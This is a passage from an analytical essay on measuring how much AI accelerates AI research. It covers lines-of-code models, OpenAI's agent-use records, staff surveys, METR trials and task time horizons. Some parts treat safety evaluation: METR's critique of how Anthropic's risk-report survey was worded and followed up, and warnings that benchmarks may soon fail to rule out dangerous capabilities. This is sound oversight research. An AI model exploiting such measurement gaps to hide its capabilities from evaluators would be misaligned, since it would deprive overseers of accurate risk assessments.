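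Kwa also argues that total code is a better starting point than the speed of coding. Suppose we knew that AI made coding 8 times faster, but not how much code people merged. Uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Total code narrows this range because it also reflects how researchers choose to use their time.

Under Greenblatt's labour-and-compute formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes R&D 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast with compute unchanged. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which helps to reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. Kwa warns that Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't say exactly why the estimates differ. Anthropic's assessment may also have been out of date by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's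 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### When a line of code is worth less than before

Kwa's calculation treats each new line as equal to an old one. With β at one half, uplift falls below 2 if the real increase in code is less than fourfold, that is, if the eightfold figure is inflated by a factor of more than two.

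Wordier code is one likely source of inflation. METR's early-2025 trial gave a range of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task with AI, based on only ten programmers. Kwa uses 1.83 as a central estimate and calls it "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 gives a real increase of about 4.4 times, and taking the square root gives an uplift of 2.09.

The timing of the growth is evidence against a much larger correction. Lines per person were 2.5 times the old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that the newest models aren't much wordier than earlier ones. If so, most of the increase from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. But Kwa adds that programmers who are moving very fast may stop reading the code, which could make it more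 bloated even if the models were no wordier by default.

A second source is barely useful code. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. In an earlier study by Anthropic, 27% of the work its staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. The model already allows for some of this, because each additional line adds less than the one before, but it would still overstate uplift if people write more marginal code than is sensible.

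That could easily happen, since people don't divide their time purely to get the most research done. Coding with an agent can be more fun than planning an experiment. Programmers can also misjudge how much the tools help. Those in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Kwa expects this problem to grow as uplift grows, whereas wordiness should act more like a constant factor.

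AI may also speed up unimportant coding more than important coding. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers originally divided their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold increase in lines implies that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. Low-stakes code would now take about a quarter of coding time and account for about three-quarters of the lines. The total value of the code would rise by a factor of 6.2 rather than 8, and uplift would be 2.49. Across the splits Kwa finds plausible, uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. Applying the 1.83 correction for wordiness as well lowers this to between 1.84 and 2.08.

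Another problem is that much of the code has little to do with AI research. Anthropic also writes code for products such as Claude Code, and improving those products brings in customers without directly improving the next model. Kwa notes that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

There are also reasons to think 2.83 is too low. If AI made all the other work just 1.3 times faster, uplift would be 3.22. The median answer of four in Anthropic's staff poll, though probably inflated, suggests Claude helps with more than code. Weighing everything, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

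### Disagreement within METR

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that low-value code might inflate the count by another factor of two. Together, these corrections would reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.7-fold.

| Correction | Real increase in code | Uplift | Pace of R&D |
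|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0× | 2.83 | 1.77× |
| Wordiness of 1.22 | 6.6× | 2.56 | 1.68× |
| Wordiness of 1.83 | 4.4× | 2.09 | 1.50× |
| Wordiness of 2.57 | 3.1× | 1.76 | 1.37× |
| Rush's two corrections | 2.7× | 1.63 | 1.31× |

All the rows use the simple formula with β set to one half. Rush's numbers and Kwa's central estimate for wordiness are guesses, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to choose between them. Even the largest correction leaves an uplift of about 1.6, so the eightfold increase is hard to explain without some real gain, though this conclusion depends on β and on people using their time sensibly.

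Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average describes. Anthropic writes of "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the eightfold figure is based on total code divided by the number of contributors, which may be very different from the median. If nine out of ten engineers merged twice as much code as before and the tenth merged 62 times as much, the average increase would be eightfold. Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1.41 for each of the nine and 7.87 for the tenth. Their average uplift would be 2.06, not the 2.83 that the formula gives for an eightfold increase. Publishing the median alongside the mean would show whether a few heavy users of agents account for most of the increase.

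Alternatively, causation may run mostly from better models to more code. The largest jump in lines per person coincided with Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. If Mythos was better mainly because Anthropic used more computing power to train it, the jump in code is a consequence of faster progress and provides little evidence about whether the extra code will speed up the next model.

### Added lines, deleted lines and review

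A count of lines also depends on how deletions are counted. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who merged 259 pull requests in thirty days. They contained 497 commits, 40,000 added lines and 38,000 removed lines. His output was 40,000 lines if we count only additions, 78,000 if we add deletions, and 2,000 if we subtract them. None of these is obviously right. Replacing bad code with better code of the same length is real work, for example, but adds nothing to the net count.

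Programmers have long complained about using lines of code to measure productivity. *Programmer "Productivity"*, by the economist Brad DeLong, retells a probably apocryphal story about a joint project between IBM and Microsoft. IBM argued that it was contributing more because its teams had written more lines, while Microsoft was prouder of the code it had reorganised.

Code has to be approved before it is merged, much as a patent has to be granted, but the approval process is also changing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws because people can't keep up with the volume. InfoQ describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and reports the team's view that nobody needs to understand the whole codebase. The automated reviewer may be stricter than people in some ways. Anthropic estimates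 that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. But a reviewer that looks for bugs won't necessarily reject a change that nobody needs. If human reviewers used to reject such changes, merged lines per unit of useful work will have risen along with the use of AI.

### Public commit counts

People outside the companies can study the code on GitHub. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and was recording 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. The output of useful software has surely not grown fourteenfold. A commit has no minimum size, and an agent can save its work after every small step, so commits per unit of work have probably risen sharply.

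Shares are a little more informative. METR (2026) reported in February that Claude Code made roughly 4% of GitHub commits. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity had more than doubled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. These figures show how quickly agents are spreading among programmers. But a project counts once whether an agent corrected a spelling mistake or wrote the whole program, and an agent's commits are recognisable only if they carry a label, which users can remove. More importantly, the code that AI companies use to train their models is private, so public counts exclude most of the work that matters for AI R&D automation.

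OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, is a partial exception because the company develops it in a public repository. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used the repository to estimate the output of 41 core contributors without counting lines. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, took the median, and divided those hours equally among the days on which the contributor made commits for that pull request. It then looked for days on which one person's output was equivalent to more than 24 hours of unaided work.

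Such days made up 0.7% of the total in the third quarter of 2025, 1.0% in the fourth, 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second. The figure was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, but that was two days out of only 101 days of work Epoch had from that quarter. The share of days worth at least 12 hours rose from 7.1% to 25.1% over the same period.

This method deals with some of the faults of line counts. Epoch instructed the models to judge difficulty and to treat the number of lines as a weak signal, so a long but mechanical change should receive few hours. The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order but agreed much less on the hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise over time is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that any given day's work was worth 24 hours. A change that someone worked on for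 a week but committed in one day would also look like one extraordinarily productive day.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. The method corrects for wordy code but not for code of little value. It also covers engineers working on a product, Codex, which could improve quickly even if research on OpenAI's models did not speed up.

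### Measuring the propensity to write code

Kwa thinks internal data could settle at least part of this dispute. To do this, the company needs to measure its propensity to write code.

Wordiness would be the easiest part to measure. Anthropic could take a few hundred changes that people merged in 2023 or 2024 and have Claude write the code again from the original descriptions, under today's review process. Both versions would do the same thing, so the ratio of their lengths would measure wordiness directly. An easier test would be to have an AI system delete as many lines as it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do. If it can remove 20% of the old lines and 50% of the new ones, then 80 of every 100 old lines are necessary, compared with 50 of every 100 new lines, and the new code is 1.6 times as wordy.

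Usefulness is harder to measure, but the company could check what share of merged code anyone runs in the following three months, and how much of it contributes to an experiment or a training run. It could also separate research code from products and internal tools, since it already records which part of the codebase each change belongs to. It would need to count unmerged code separately, perhaps using data from the machines that run experiments.

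The model also requires an estimate of how researchers spent their time before AI. Kwa's value for this, β, is a guess, and changing it from one half to one third alters the estimated uplift as much as halving the real increase in code. Nobody can now observe how Anthropic's researchers worked in 2023, but old calendars and commit times would give a rough idea.

Suppose a company with an eightfold increase makes these checks. It finds that research code grew only fivefold per person, that new code takes 1.6 times as many lines to do the same work, and that people go on to use 80% of it, compared with 95% before. The real increase is 5 / 1.6 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 2.6 times. With β at one half, uplift is 1.6. If old calendars showed that researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, β would be one third and uplift would be 1.4.

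## Tool-use records, staff surveys and controlled trials

An agent can spend hours searching logs, watching a training run or explaining an error message without producing any code that a company merges, but the company can still record that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses such records from the company's research organisation, and Fortune (2026) said it gave "an unusually granular picture" of automation there. OpenAI concluded that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise more slowly than its figures.

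### Agent use at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at customer prices. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Tunguz, an investor, puts the median at $14 a day in late March, which would mean it rose about fortyfold in under five months.

A fortyfold rise in median AI use doesn't imply anything like a fortyfold increase in research. The median can rise much faster than total use when ordinary staff take up a tool. Suppose five researchers use $0, $5, $14, $2,000 and $5,000 worth of AI a day. If the third researcher's use rises to $600, the median rises 43-fold but the total rises by only 8%. Dollar figures also depend on prices. Switching to a model that costs three times as much per token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) triples the figure for the same amount of text.

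Staff at OpenAI also have little reason to economise. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), OpenAI presents its own use as an example of what happens when cost and access are mostly not obstacles. People who can use a tool for free will use it for tasks worth much less than its list price.

OpenAI also found that agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Agent-hours are an input to research, as researchers' hours are. If an agent-hour is worth q human hours, people and agents together supply 1 + 3.1q times as much labour as the people alone. That is 1.3 times if q is 0.1 and 4.1 times if q is 1. Even the higher figure is like having more employees rather than faster ones, and it does not account for the time people spend supervising agents.

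More agent-hours don't necessarily mean more work gets done. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours but may do very little. If an improved agent finishes a three-hour task in one hour, it adds fewer hours for the same result, so progress could make the indicator fall. A few people can also account for much of the total. OpenAI found that by June, the top 1% of daily users across the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running many agents in parallel.

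### Experiments and the chips they run on

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. This is closer to an output than agent-hours are, and it rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. If the chips are always busy, then:

experiments per person = compute per person / compute per experiment

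Doubling the compute per person or halving the size of the average experiment therefore doubles the number of experiments, even if agents do none of the work.

A safety restriction in August may have helped to set the record. That month OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If each experiment on the other models used less computing power, researchers could have run more experiments on nearly the same number of chips.

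OpenAI could make the figure more useful by publishing compute per experimenter beside it. If experiments per person rose by 80% and compute per person by 50%, experiments per unit of compute would have risen by 20% (1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2). Agents might have caused that rise by starting each new run overnight when the last one finished. Smaller experiments could also have caused it, so the company would need to report their typical size as well.

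### Which stages agents work on

OpenAI used a classification from Epoch AI to sort its agents' tokens into six stages of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew at every stage between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of tokens.

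The small share for planning fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But it is weak evidence by itself, because an agent might need twenty words to recommend one experiment over another and twenty thousand to run the chosen one. A better measure would be the share of experiments that went ahead on an agent's recommendation.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on tasks that would take a person several hours. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention could be a brief clarification or a complete change of approach, so the figure shows that these tasks weren't fully automated but not how much human work remained. A falling intervention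 rate would also be ambiguous, because agents might need less help or researchers with four agents running might have stopped checking on them.

Anthropic reports a similar series with a stricter definition of success. A Claude model judges whether an agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions met this standard in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A four-hour task that an agent finished after one correction would count as a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic, so the two companies' rates can't be meaningfully compared. In both series, researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may learn to pick the ones agents do well.

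### Questions that researchers stopped asking colleagues

OpenAI's most unusual indicator is the number of posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. That number fell during 2026. Attendance also dropped at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

Wordier code, higher prices and longer agent runs can't directly produce this decline in posts, and it's unlikely that anyone asked fewer questions to make OpenAI look more automated. Researchers were also running more experiments, which would normally produce more problems. For example, if posts halve while experiments double, posts per experiment fall by 75%.

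But the decline could have other causes. OpenAI knows of no other support channel run by people that took over the questions, but researchers could have sent more private messages. Better documentation, more reliable systems or fewer new employees would also reduce the number of posts. From 20 July, OpenAI shut down and then restricted the service it uses to train models. This stopped some of the work that leads to questions, but probably prompted new questions about the restrictions. The evidence that automation caused the decline would be stronger if posts fell most for the kinds of problem that agents solve best.

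An employee quoted by Anthropic describes the same change there, saying that people used to ask one another for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and now ask Claude. Together with OpenAI's records, this is decent evidence that AI has replaced one kind of human help, but it doesn't show how much time researchers save. The indicator will also stop working if people stop posting in the channel, because the number of posts can't fall below zero however much more research AI takes over.

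### What Anthropic's staff estimated

Records of use can't show what researchers would have achieved without AI, so companies ask researchers to estimate the difference. In an early Anthropic survey, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. By March 2026, the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff was a fourfold increase in output. Later self-reports reached roughly twelvefold, but METR used them only to support a wider estimate of AI's contribution. These answers don't form a consistent series, because the questions and respondents changed along with the models.

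In the March poll, Anthropic asked employees about their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on even without AI. This wording should exclude work they did only because AI made it easy. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about the definition, which is one reason it believes the true figure is lower than the reported one. Employees may also be right about their own speed but wrong about the company's, since quadrupling the number of changes doesn't help much if they wait in a queue for human review.

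Anthropic had used an even smaller survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults besides the small sample. One was that the lowest possible answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

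The wording could also have influenced the answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a more dangerous capability level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five employees still chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but following up only with people who gave worrying answers can only reduce the number of such answers.

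METR also doubted that employees could give well-calibrated answers, especially about what a model they had hardly used might do with better tools. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and letting people enter any percentage.

The wording and follow-ups in the February survey would tend to make AI look less capable, but people have tended to overstate their own productivity when estimating it. We therefore can't correct staff surveys by reducing every answer. The correction depends on what the company asked and which answer it seemed to want.

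### The trial of early 2025

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own productivity is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they already knew. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks equally difficult on average, so a systematic difference in completion time would be an effect of AI.

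Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had shortened them by about 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the trial tested tools far weaker than those of 2026. Kwa also attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't provide a formula for correcting them. The programmers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they thought (71 / 48). If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor in March 2026, their reported fourfold gain was really 2.7-fold. The programmers' error can also be measured as a share of the time the work would take without AI, which makes it about 40 percentage points. A fourfold gain means that work takes 25% of that time. Adding 40 points raises this to 65%, which is only a 1.5-fold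 gain. The trial doesn't show which correction is better, or whether either applies to different people with better tools.

### How the follow-up lost its comparison

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI helped. METR still thinks it likely that programmers had become faster with AI than in early 2025, and that the trial understated the gain.

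The main reason is that programmers are reluctant to work without AI. Those who refused to take part probably expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Random assignment can't correct for the tasks that people withhold, because it applies only to the ones they submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer withholds the two tasks that benefit most, METR will measure a saving of only 10% on the remaining eight.

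Some evidence suggests that programmers can tell which tasks would benefit from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The gains were probably larger still on the tasks they held back.

Selection continued after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. Programmers who started an agent and then worked on something else also found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

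The selection bias grows with the effect that METR wanted to measure. As AI improves, people become less willing to work without it, so the trial loses more of the tasks where AI helps most. The measured speed-up could therefore fall while the true speed-up rises.

The refusals do show that programmers value the tools, but not that the tools make them more productive. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work, and suggests a stricter test in which researchers would actually take AI away from some respondents for a month.

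METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 gave every participant AI, which avoided refusals to work without it but left no comparison group without AI. METR assigned the models at random and had all participants speed up the same training script, so nobody could choose a convenient task. METR could multiply the gains from successive generations of models, so that 1.8-fold and 1.5-fold gains would make a 2.7-fold gain in total, but only if the task remained a fair test of both. The pilot used only one task, which had a clear numerical goal, so it did not measure AI's effect on choosing what to work on.

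### Old tasks and new tasks

Even a perfect trial would leave open which tasks the speed-up should apply to. When AI makes some work cheap, people do more of it. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the tasks people did before AI from those they choose now:

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI / time they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI / time they take with AI

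METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, both before and after getting AI. Each document takes an hour, and AI speeds up only the pull requests. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so more of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. In the first case below, AI cuts the time for a pull request from one hour to half an hour. In the second, it cuts the time from five hours to one hour.

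| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

In the first case, the old tasks took eight hours and would now take six, so the uplift on them is 8 / 6 = 1.33. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so the uplift on them is 12 / 8 = 1.5. The uplift in value is between the two, because the first figure leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that AI does well, and the second includes work that the engineer didn't think was worth the time it would have taken without AI.

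*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that value falls between the other two if people divide their time to produce the most value and doubling every task would double the total value. Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living by comparing what people bought before prices changed with what they bought afterwards. The proof doesn't hold if people misjudge how much AI helps or use it for fun.

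The gap can be very large for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and one hour having an agent build a data dashboard that would take 40 hours by hand. The uplift on new tasks is (7 + 40) / 8, or 5.9. But the researcher never thought the dashboard was worth 40 hours of work. If they chose it sensibly, it is worth at least the hour of ordinary work they gave up for it, and the day may have been barely more valuable than one without AI. Kwa uses the same logic to set a minimum value for barely useful code. If AI speeds up writing this code by a factor of less than 25, and people still choose to produce it, it must be worth at least 4% as much, per hour of hand coding, as the code they would otherwise have written.

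Researcher uplift is closest to uplift in value, but trials and surveys differ in which uplift they measure. Programmers in METR's trials chose their tasks before knowing whether they could use AI, so their mix was probably somewhere between the tasks they did before AI and the tasks they do now. Anthropic's March poll was worded to measure uplift on something like the earlier tasks, but METR guesses that respondents to the company's surveys tend to think of their current tasks, which would inflate their answers.

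Sorting work into categories doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks within a category can change. Researchers could spend the same share of their time on OpenAI's "building" stage as before while shifting from essential code to dashboards. METR points out that if people shift enough within a category, a very large speed-up on their current tasks could add almost no value.

### Asking about value instead of speed

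METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to measure value directly. Its questions included how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3 times. The theory predicts that the gain in speed will be larger, and the result suggests that a company asking only about speed will overestimate the gain in value.

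The value figures also have problems. Two questions that should have produced roughly the same answer didn't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may have overreacted to it, though, or their work may differ from that of other respondents.

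Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found a slowdown. This is another reason for caution about the 2026 figures, although the two results don't directly contradict each other because the groups and their tasks differed.

METR recommends that AI companies define the question more carefully and also ask managers or productivity researchers how much AI has increased the value of their staff's work. Managers see work that several people have to finish together, and may be less inclined to judge AI by the task it has just made easy. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. The median respondent expected a gain of 2.5 times by March 2027, so a second survey could show whether people's later reports match their forecasts. A match wouldn't prove the reports right, since people could be overoptimistic both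 times, but a large mismatch would show that at least one set of answers was wrong.

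## Task time horizons and tests of research ability

Surveys and trials depend on what people remember, which tasks they withhold and whether they will work without AI. Evaluators can avoid these problems by giving a model a fixed set of tasks and checking how many it completes. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures what a model can do rather than how people use it, so it is only indirect evidence of automation.

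### How METR computes a horizon

To measure time horizons, METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long, because √(2 × 8) = 4. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on two sets of longer tasks and 66 new, shorter ones.

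A model then attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and a program checks the results. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals H. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, H / 4^(1/β).

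OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when METR published the results. The first is 5.5 times the second, so 4^(1/β) is 5.5 and β is about 0.81. These two numbers determine the whole curve:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
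| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 27 hours | 12% |

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model is much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks were which could depend on the model much more than a 50% success rate implies.

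### From seven months to 3.6

The horizon of the best models has historically doubled about every seven months (210 days), according to Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

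| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

The time horizon now doubles 3.3 times a year, up from 1.7. That makes its growth about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, although the yearly growth factor has tripled.

Time horizons doubling twice as fast would mean that models are improving twice as fast only if every doubling took the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the time horizon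 from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This probably makes the recent speed-up more impressive. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so on the seven-month trend they would have passed 30 minutes around August 2024. Some of the earlier growth was on shorter tasks, where each doubling requires less improvement in the models, but all the growth since then has been on longer ones.

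*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. This is slightly too strong for time horizons, since a manager deciding what to delegate can directly use a figure in hours. But the argument is a good reason not to treat the growth rate of the time horizon as the growth rate of research ability.

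### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the bottom of that interval is about four months of progress behind the 12-hour estimate, and the top is about nine months ahead of it.

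The interval was so wide because only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to locate the point where the model starts to fail. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Other tests have reached their limits too. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, which measures whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Clark considers the test effectively saturated, meaning that better models can no longer score much higher. Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the test itself. Other tests have such errors: in one part of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous.

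Evaluators can write harder tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal post, estimates the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding task design. The cost rises in proportion to task length, so if horizons grow tenfold in a year, an equally thorough test a year later would cost about ten times as much. The post predicts that by mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

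Very long tasks may also not really be single tasks, a problem that a larger budget wouldn't solve. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that most projects lasting months can be split up similarly, whereas debugging one failing test can't. If nearly all long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a team would need, so that work counts as long only if extra people can't shorten it.

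### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks. Some are far longer than the old ones and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, for public models. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

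The 27-hour figure is specific to this set of tasks. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Both forecasts were about tasks like those in the old suite, which are easier than the new ones. The January forecast now looks closer, but the same models might well exceed 27 hours on a longer version of the old suite.

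Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. A year earlier, METR had judged models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas it judged Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

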